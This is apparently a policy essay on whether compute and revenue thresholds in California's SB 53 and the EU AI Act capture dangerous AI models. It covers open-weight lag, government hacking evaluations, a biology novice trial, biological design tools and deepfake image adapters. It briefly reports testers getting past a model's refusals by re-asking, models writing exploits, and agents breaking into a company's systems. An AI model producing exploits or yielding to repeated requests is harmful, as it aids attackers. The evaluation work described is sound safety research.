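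The warning can fail in several ways. A leading developer may miss a capability because it did not test for it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, or someone steals them, others gain the capability without training a model. Pilz and colleagues also expect some dangerous capabilities to appear first in specialised models that need little compute. Even a timely warning may not help much where attack is easier than defence. In their example, a somewhat better protein model might not readily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

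The graphs by Pilz and colleagues illustrate the theory and do not measure real developers, so they cannot show how often the leaders will be first. Pilz and colleagues say only that overseeing the biggest spenders addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". That is a good reason to give smaller developers duties later, but a poor reason to exempt them permanently, because the same theory predicts that they will gain the capabilities too.

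This theory also weakens the case for California's revenue test, because it implies that the developer spending the most on compute will find a new danger first, whatever its revenue. That developer could be a lab with no sales, such as Safe Superintelligence, and regulators seeking early warning would want its test results as much as OpenAI's.

### Why regulate the biggest companies?

Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover a similar group of firms with a different test, an illustrative threshold of $1 billion a year in AI spending. They count five to ten American firms building frontier systems. Those firms and their budgets change more slowly than the models do, so a legislature would need to revise the threshold less often. Legislators without a technical background could also follow a change in spending more easily than a change in training methods.

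Ball and Ramakrishnan considered using dangerous capabilities as the trigger instead of spending, which would seem to target the risk more directly. They object mainly that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, so lawmakers would have to settle those questions before the law could apply to anyone. Such a trigger could also discourage developers from testing for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law, and the public currently depends on developers to look. Testing matters to Ball and Ramakrishnan because they think the chief task of regulation, for now, is to find out how serious the risks are. A spending threshold avoids both problems, because lawmakers don't have to define danger first and a company that spends enough is covered regardless of its test results.

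Their other reason is that governments have few people who understand frontier AI. A regulator with a small technical staff could examine ten companies closely or several hundred superficially. This is a strong argument for supervising only a few companies intensively, but it applies less to duties that need little official attention, such as keeping test records and producing them on request.

A developer spending $900 million a year would also fall below the $1 billion threshold, even though it could train several models using 10^26 operations each. Heim and Koessler estimate that a company could rent the chips for one such training run for less than $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers might choose a lower threshold, count only spending on compute, or cover any developer that has trained one model above 10^26 operations.

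### What would compliance cost a small company?

Nobody in this debate has measured what the rules would cost a small AI developer. Transformer calls tests for dangerous capabilities expensive but gives no price. In *More on SB 53*, a critical commentary on the bill, Chilson (2025) also calls the compliance programmes it would require expensive. He accepts that exempting smaller firms could stop the law from protecting established companies against new rivals.

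The concern about competition is plausible because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose a safety programme costs $5 million a year whatever the size of the company. That is 1% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, but 10% for one with sales of $50 million. The real cost could be much higher or lower, depending on the duty. A yearly independent audit costs money even if nothing goes wrong, while incident reporting costs little unless there is an incident to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists this as an advantage of incident reporting. It also notes that developers already produce much of the safety information a law might require them to publish.

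Regulators have costs as well. The same report cites an estimate that handling mandatory cyber incident reports will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though the report describes the benefits as probably far greater. An AI incident scheme would cover far fewer organisations, so the estimate shows at most how expensive reporting can become for regulators when the rules apply widely.

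These costs are a better reason to lighten small companies' duties than to remove them. They are also a doubtful reason to add a revenue test to a threshold of 10^26 operations. Any developer over that threshold has already spent tens of millions of dollars on chips, so the revenue test mostly exempts companies with rich investors. Such a company may still have few staff and little cash left, which is an argument for simpler paperwork or more time to comply, but California exempts it entirely from assessing catastrophic risk.

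### Chilson's objection to the revenue test

Chilson argues that the revenue test conflicts with the bill's own reasoning. If the legislature fears what a model trained with 10^26 operations can do, he says, that model is no less dangerous when a lean start-up trains it. The test is based on a company's total sales, including sales unrelated to AI. He cites a count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. If one of them trained a frontier model, it would immediately have the full duties, while a specialist AI lab with sales below that level would not. Chilson admits that few of these companies are likely to train one, since licensing another company's model is cheaper. He also warns that a sharp cutoff can discourage firms from growing past it, and that large buyers can pass regulated work to exempt suppliers.

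Chilson is right that a developer's revenue is almost no guide to how dangerous its model is. But his argument shows only that the law is inconsistent, and lawmakers could fix that either by easing the duties on large developers or by extending them to smaller ones. Chilson thinks the risks are small and that SB 53 isn't worth its costs for companies of any size, so he has little reason to want start-ups covered. A reader who takes the risks more seriously could agree with him about revenue and conclude that every developer above the compute threshold should have the full duties.

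*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, prepared by the state's own advisers before the legislature chose its thresholds, cautioned against ordinary measures of company size because small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models. It named DeepSeek as an example and recommended choosing a threshold to fit the purpose of the rule. A revenue exemption suits a law meant to encourage start-ups, while a threshold based on a model's test results suits one meant to prevent the misuse of dangerous capabilities. SB 53 has both purposes, but a developer must exceed both the compute and the revenue thresholds to enter the upper tier, so encouraging start-ups takes priority whenever the two purposes conflict.

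### When would the exemption end?

Chilson advises companies that rely on the exemption to expect it to narrow or disappear once that is politically possible. An earlier draft of SB 53 could have led to such a change. It required the Attorney General to send the legislature a proposal promptly if he found that less well-resourced developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. He could not have extended the law to them himself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists no such duty in its summary of the September version. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations could still propose changing who counts as a large frontier developer, but they are meant to keep the law focused on well-resourced developers at the frontier, and only the legislature can adopt them. The exemption could therefore remain after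 the reason for it is gone, even if the yearly reviews work as intended.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler called a threshold below the frontier very cautious, because it would catch many harmless models. They added that such a threshold might become justified if society adapts too slowly to what AI can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a world in which models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They concede that their rule would miss those models, but they would keep it for the leading companies, whose newest systems would still pose risks of their own.

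They suggest several options for everyone else but don't settle on one. A second set of company rules might work if only a manageable number of firms could build the dangerous systems, but they doubt that this would last. Strict limits on owning or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between countries. They most confidently support heavy spending to make critical infrastructure harder to attack, including by giving defenders the best available models. This could reduce the damage from an uncovered developer's model, but the government still wouldn't know which developers had a dangerous one.

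## Can general-purpose models below the thresholds be dangerous?

A general-purpose model below the thresholds can already give substantial help with a cyberattack, although the strongest models remain well ahead. The clearest case is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that its training took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about a tenth of California's. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading American model released five months before it. The evidence that AI models help people make biological weapons is weaker. The largest public trial of novices in a laboratory found no clear benefit from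 the leading models of mid-2025.

The argument for regulating the leading developers first was that new dangers would appear in their models before cheaper models caught up. The usefulness of that warning depends on how long cheaper models take to catch up and whether the rules cover them by then.

### Four ways to get more from less compute

Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in July 2024 that compute thresholds would not work because compute was too unreliable a guide to risk. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes her complaint that many large improvements are "completely ignored by compute thresholds". President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which set the American threshold at the time, left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

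Events since then have supported part of her critique. Two months after she wrote, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Small reasoning models soon beat much larger ordinary ones. But lawmakers now count much of the training that follows the main run toward their thresholds, and the most capable models still come from a few companies with very large budgets.

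Better algorithms are the most general reason that models can become more capable without using more compute. No current law adjusts for them automatically, so a computing operation in 2026 counts the same as one in 2023 even if it improves a model far more. The AI Act allows the Commission to change its threshold in response to better algorithms or more efficient hardware, but California's threshold can change only through new legislation.

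Distillation lets the developer of a small "student" model benefit from the training someone else gave a stronger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators assume this and similar ways of reusing a model can cut the training compute needed by up to a factor of ten, though they caution that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. With a tenfold reduction, a student trained with 2 × 10^24 operations could perform like a model trained from scratch with 2 × 10^25, which is twice the EU threshold. The Commission does not count the teacher's training towards the student's total, and no state law currently has a special rule for distilled models.

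Reinforcement learning usually comes after the main training run. The model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics or code, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The Commission counts the computing used for this and other later training toward the total, and California's act explicitly requires developers to include reinforcement learning in theirs. A developer therefore can't stay below a threshold by moving work to this later stage.

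Compute thresholds have a weakness: they count every operation equally, although some operations add far more to a particular skill than others. Pistillo and Villalobos describe three model families, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, in which fine-tuning used less than 10% of the original training compute but had a large effect on narrow tasks, such as mathematics for Minerva. The effect on general ability is usually much smaller, and they put it at about 2% when fine-tuning uses 14.4% of the original compute.

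Reasoning models show a bigger effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models on a single scale of capability. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scored 2.16 at its highest setting, slightly above the 2.09 of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model when it came out. That put o1-mini about halfway between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65).

Some of o1-mini's advantage came from thinking for longer before answering, which takes more inference compute. An operator can also have a model try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can make up for about 100 times less training compute. In principle, a model trained with 10^24 operations could then match one trained with 10^26. For mathematics and code, they suggest that 100,000 to a million times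 the inference compute could make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

The user pays for the extra inference on every task, which is expensive for a business with millions of customers but less of an obstacle for an attacker who needs one working exploit. No current threshold counts this inference compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, considered whether the AI Act's phrase about compute used for training could cover reasoning models, and thought this would stretch the phrase quite far.

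### A fixed threshold and falling costs

Suppose the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r every year. California's threshold is ten times the EU's, so a useful quantity is the time it takes for the requirement to fall tenfold:

t = 1 ÷ log₁₀(r)

If r is 3, its logarithm is about 0.48 and t is about 2.1 years. After that time, a developer could use 10^25 operations to build what had needed 10^26.

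Researchers disagree widely about r. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, cites their finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% interval was about 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Epoch AI has since put the rate at about 6. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants international limits on AI development, has argued for 16 to 60.

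| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | When 10^25 could match 10^26 in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | February 2028 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | April 2027 |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | End of October 2026 |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | Late July 2026 |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. One method compares a leading model with the later model that matches it using the least compute. This tends to produce a high rate of improvement because it includes gains from distillation, better data and reinforcement learning as well as better algorithms. This broader measure is arguably the relevant one for a regulator, because the danger is the same whichever technique reduced the compute. However, few developers publish their training compute, so much of the evidence consists of outsiders' estimates.

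Individual models provide a rough check. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) scores models with the method that Ho and colleagues describe. It starts from this equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and α jointly to 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test.

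| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 146 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, used about a sixth of the compute and scored higher. That implies that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of at least 2.9 a year, close to the lowest estimate. Kimi K2.5 used 86 times less compute than Grok 4 about six months later, but most of that difference cannot be due to progress over those months. Qwen3-235B appeared in the same month as Grok 4, scored almost the same and used about 100 times less compute. xAI's training run may have been inefficient,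 or Epoch AI's estimate of its compute may be too high.

Whatever the true rate, the table suggests that neither threshold reliably separates more capable models from less capable ones. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold but scores about as high as Grok 4, which is above California's threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI's speculative estimate puts GPT-5 below California's threshold. The scores have margins of error of several points, and a single overall score can't show whether a mediocre model is unusually good at something dangerous.

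Caputo predicted in early 2025 that more companies would reach the frontier if progress came less from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. He cited reports that returns from pretraining were shrinking as developers ran short of text. His prediction has proved half right. By April 2026, models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot scored about as high on the index as GPT-5 had the previous August, but OpenAI had by then released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.

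### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models matter here because anyone can run them, and because most of the recent Chinese ones with a published compute estimate are below 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it measured the time since the best model of any kind was last not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

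The significance test is lenient. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the data and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. If the open model needed a higher central estimate instead, the lag would be six months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the average lag since the start of 2023 at three months, so on this evidence the gap has not been closing.

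Epoch AI thinks it may be understating the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although private tests may exaggerate it when outside companies host open models badly. If the same factor applied in 2026, the four-month gap would become nearly eight months.

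GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, shows the same pattern. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it and published the results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, close to the 92.9% of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored slightly higher than GLM-5.2, at 43.8%. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

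A model that performs well in a data centre might be too large for an individual to run, but a 2025 finding in Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* is that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the leading models within a year.

### Government tests of hacking ability

AISI's study is the most direct evidence on how dangerous these models are. It used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest were for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest were for specialists with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier.

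AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks without human help. The main network, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models at hacking even when it was released seven months earlier. Open-weight models seem to have more trouble matching closed models on long attacks than on individual skills, although AISI calls this evidence weaker because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

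From the combined results, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities because it had tested only hacking. It also declined to predict whether open models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

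The low price of open models partly offsets their remaining weaknesses. One attempt at a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Safeguards did little to stop testers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes refused a short task, but AISI got past this by asking again. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw.

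In July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished the whole attack in one of ten runs. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, vulnerable and weakly defended business networks on its own, if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released the model's weights.

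Repeated attempts could make a one-in-ten success rate more useful than it sounds. If each run had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

One success is weak evidence for a 10% success rate. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might notice the failed attempts. The simulation's designers had also built in a route to the end.

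A less artificial test used real software. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in its source code but had not yet sent them to users, so an attacker could study a fix to find the flaw and exploit it before people updated.

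#### Which of these models are below which line?

Compute estimates have been published for two of the models in these government tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2 Thinking at 4.2 × 10^24, well below both the EU's systemic-risk threshold and California's. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, though behind the leading American ones. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is only 3% below the EU threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so DeepSeek could honestly report a figure on either side of the threshold.

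Epoch AI's May 2026 table came out before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it doesn't show whether either model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but its training compute can't be calculated from that total because the formula uses only the parameters active for each token. The two models therefore show what open-weight releases can do, but they don't prove that models below the threshold can do the same.

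Z.ai could avoid the fuller American duties even with a much larger model. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, about a fifth of California's threshold for large developers, and had doubled every year since 2022. If the doubling continued, Z.ai would earn about $840 million in 2028 and count as a large developer in 2029, provided it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

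### The leaders' advantage

The most capable closed models are still much better at the hardest parts of hacking. In ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test, models try to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

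The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This would make sense if a student model mostly learns what appears in its teacher's outputs. A closed model that refuses to write exploits gives a distiller few examples to copy, so distillation might spread ordinary coding ability faster than advanced hacking ability. Nobody has shown that this happened with Kimi K3, and GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks are a reason not to rely on this effect.

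A lasting lead for closed models helps defenders only if they can use those models. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix software flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A company that has installed the fixes by then has much less to fear from attackers using an open-weight model.

Defenders also use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. His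 point is strongest for organisations that are slow to update their software, though the Firefox result suggests that even careful users are exposed for a while.

### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, models look more dangerous on written tests than in the best practical experiment. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models beat its expert baseline by up to 60% on open-ended chemistry and biology questions. But making a virus also takes manual skill, the right materials and weeks of careful work, which written tests don't measure.

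*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week experiment in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. A randomly chosen 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute, and had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

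The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

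Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. More of the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI lowering the chance of success, having no effect or more than doubling it. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could not have detected a small effect on the main measure.

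The trial tested leading models, but its results are also relevant to smaller developers today. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the leading models that summer, both score about 147 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and was trained with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If general scores are a fair guide to how much a model helps with biology, a novice using a current model below that threshold should expect something like the modest and uncertain benefit in the trial. That is reassuring for now, but the leading models have improved considerably since mid-2025, and cheaper models are likely to match them next. Nobody has published a comparable trial with the leading models of 2026. The trial also did not test specialised biological design tools, or show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who would not be held back by a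 lack of manual skills as the novices were.

### How long is the early warning?

For hacking and general ability, the figures imply about half a year's warning. Most estimates for 2026 put the lag between four and seven months. The most recent, from Epoch AI in October, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models on hacking. The private benchmarks suggest the lag in general ability might be closer to eight months. The lag for biological weapons has not been measured, and AISI's caution about extending its results applies especially to them.

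These figures describe how soon the best open-weight models catch up, and those models come from companies with substantial resources. A developer with a tenth of their compute would be another seven months to two years behind, based on the range of rates above. But once a company publishes a capable model's weights, the small developer no longer needs to train its own. The open-weight lag is therefore the safer figure for a government to plan around, even if its main worry is a small group with little money.

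The useful part of the warning period is even shorter. The warning starts when a leading model comes out, or somewhat earlier if its developer tests it thoroughly and tells the government. Someone must then notice the dangerous capability, decide what to do and fix the exposed systems. California's large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments about every three months, so officials might see one or two before an open-weight model catches up. The state's recommendations on whom the law should cover come only once a year and could easily be too late.

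## Are specialised models that need little computing power covered?

The thresholds leave out most specialised models, and lowering the numbers would not bring them in. The EU's rules for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 both require a model to be general, meaning able to do many different kinds of task, as well as to exceed a compute threshold:

covered = general AND (C > T)

Here C is the model's training compute and T is the threshold. A model that does only one kind of work fails the first condition, so the rule would not cover it even if lawmakers set T at zero.

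This question matters for two kinds of model. Biological design tools help scientists design proteins, drugs and genetic sequences, and some might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Adapted image generators produce pictures of a particular person, often sexual ones. Several governments now punish people who make or misuse these image generators, whatever the model's size, but none of the AI laws described so far places safety duties on biological design tools.

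### What counts as general?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe several models that are not general-purpose even though they were trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the Commission's usual threshold. One plays chess and another models the weather, and neither generates language, or images or video from text. A third produces text, but the Commission excludes it because it can only transcribe speech. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still count as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

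None of the Commission's examples is biological, but a protein-design model most resembles the weather model, so it very probably would not count as a general-purpose model either. The Commission could not then designate it as posing systemic risk, because it can designate only general-purpose models. Many biological tools are also exempt because the AI Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

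California's definition is just as restrictive. In AGORA's text of SB 53, a foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that outputs only protein structures fails at least the second test. The Department of Technology's yearly review does not cover this definition, and even in its warning about smaller companies, the legislature mentions only foundation models. The New York and Illinois laws exclude the same specialised models.

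Evo 2 is a harder case. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released this model of DNA in 2025 with Nvidia and several universities. It can help with many biological tasks, and Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts it in a "general-purpose" category alongside the leading language models. But it writes only DNA sequences, so it would struggle to meet either legal definition. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and had 9.3 trillion training tokens, each one letter of DNA. The usual formula gives a rough figure for its compute:

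6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The computing power used to train Evo 2 is 22 times the EU's lower threshold, but less than a quarter of its systemic-risk threshold and about 1/45 of California's. If a regulator decided that Evo 2 was general, California would still require nothing, and the EU would require at most documentation and a copyright policy.

Laws can cover narrow models by regulating specific uses instead of setting compute thresholds. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (Van der Geest, 2025) describes a simple program that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. The program singled out people partly by dual nationality and income, and the wrongful accusations led to unjust debts, broken families and suicides. The AI Act treats systems that decide who receives public benefits as high-risk, however little compute they need. It has no similar category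 for systems that design proteins or genomes.

### Biological design tools

Biological design tools learn from data such as protein structures and gene sequences. One might suggest a protein that binds to a given target, which could lead to a new drug. Another might predict how a mutation changes a virus, which helps people design vaccines. Tools for designing proteins and drug-like molecules make up about half of Epoch AI's database of biological models, and American and Chinese teams build most of the models in it. Universities build many of them, including RFdiffusion, a protein-design tool from the University of Washington. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) notes that developers can build many of these tools with modest computing power and open data.

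RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of the risks from AI biological tools in 2025. RAND reports that the researchers reviewed more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. They rated 13 of these red, a high priority for reducing risk, and 15 amber, for case-by-case review. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Some of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

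Anyone can download many of the highest-risk tools. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the scientific report of the same name, says that 61.5% of the high-risk group, or 8 of the 13 tools, are fully open source. It also cites a survey, which others attribute to Epoch AI, that found safeguards in only 3% of 375 biological tools, or about 11.

The 13 red tools are 23% of those assessed in detail but about 1% of those the researchers found, so the index does not show that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. The ratings are judgements about what a tool can do, how mature it is and how easily people can get it, rather than tests of whether anyone could cause harm with it. Zakaria recommends testing the priority tools in greater depth.

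It is also uncertain how fast the problem is growing. Zakaria reports that every category is growing rapidly and that most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old when the researchers assessed them. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, instead describe rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021 and then a notable slowdown.

#### The American line for biology

The US briefly had a compute threshold designed for these tools. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, whether or not they were general-purpose. Companies above either threshold had to tell the federal government about their training plans, security and safety test results. Evo 2 would have exceeded the biology threshold by a factor of 22.

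The biology threshold ended with the rest of the order in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the Trump administration warned that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens" (quoted in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*). The plan relies mainly on testing leading general-purpose models and screening orders for synthetic DNA. It sets no new compute threshold for biological models, and neither do the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

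The old threshold might not have covered the most worrying tools. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether compute is a good guide to a biological tool's capabilities. A small model trained on unusually revealing data could be more worrying than a large one trained on harmless proteins. The order also placed its reporting duty on companies, so it was a poor fit for university laboratories.

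*AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposes that rules initially cover biological models trained with very large amounts of compute, for example more than 10^26 operations, and models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that is not widely available. The data criterion could cover a small laboratory without covering every biology department. But someone would have to decide which data is sensitive, and the criterion would miss a dangerous model trained entirely on public data.

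#### Can people without laboratory skills use these tools?

An amateur would probably get little from a biological design tool alone, because the tool only produces a sequence or a prediction, and somebody still has to make the molecule and test it. In 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. This took a well-equipped laboratory and people who knew how to use it. Peppin (2025) concludes that current biological tools pose no immediate risk.

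GovAI is more concerned about people who already have the skills. It argues that some tools could make deadlier attacks possible without making attacks easier for beginners. If so, the laboratory trial with novices provides little evidence about this risk. Far fewer people could misuse a design tool, but each could do more damage.

General-purpose AI may also reduce the skill needed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI agents can now operate biological tools and laboratory equipment for users who give instructions in ordinary language. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, examines the same combination in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). The Belfer Center at Harvard judges that the need for laboratories, equipment and trained people still limits misuse, but less than before.

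Regulators can address some of the risk from specialised biological tools through these agents. If an agent runs on a large developer's frontier model, California requires that developer to assess whether the model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon. If the agent instead uses an open-weight model below the threshold to run an open-source biological tool, neither the model's developer nor the tool's developer has that duty.

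### Models adapted to make images of real people

Adapting an image generator takes much less skill. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found 34,439 model variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share image models. The tag marks variants that make pictures of a particular real person. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Some of the subjects were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

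Four-fifths of these variants used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original model's parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Many creators said they had used as few as 20 photographs. One online tutorial claimed the process could take 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, the amount on a good consumer graphics card.

The compute involved is tiny. Even the A100 data-centre processor from the earlier example, running at its peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, could perform only this much in 15 minutes:

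(3.12 × 10^14) × 900 ≈ 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP

That is about 1/360,000 of the EU's threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations. A threshold low enough to cover these variants would also cover a hobbyist who trains a model to copy her own drawing style.

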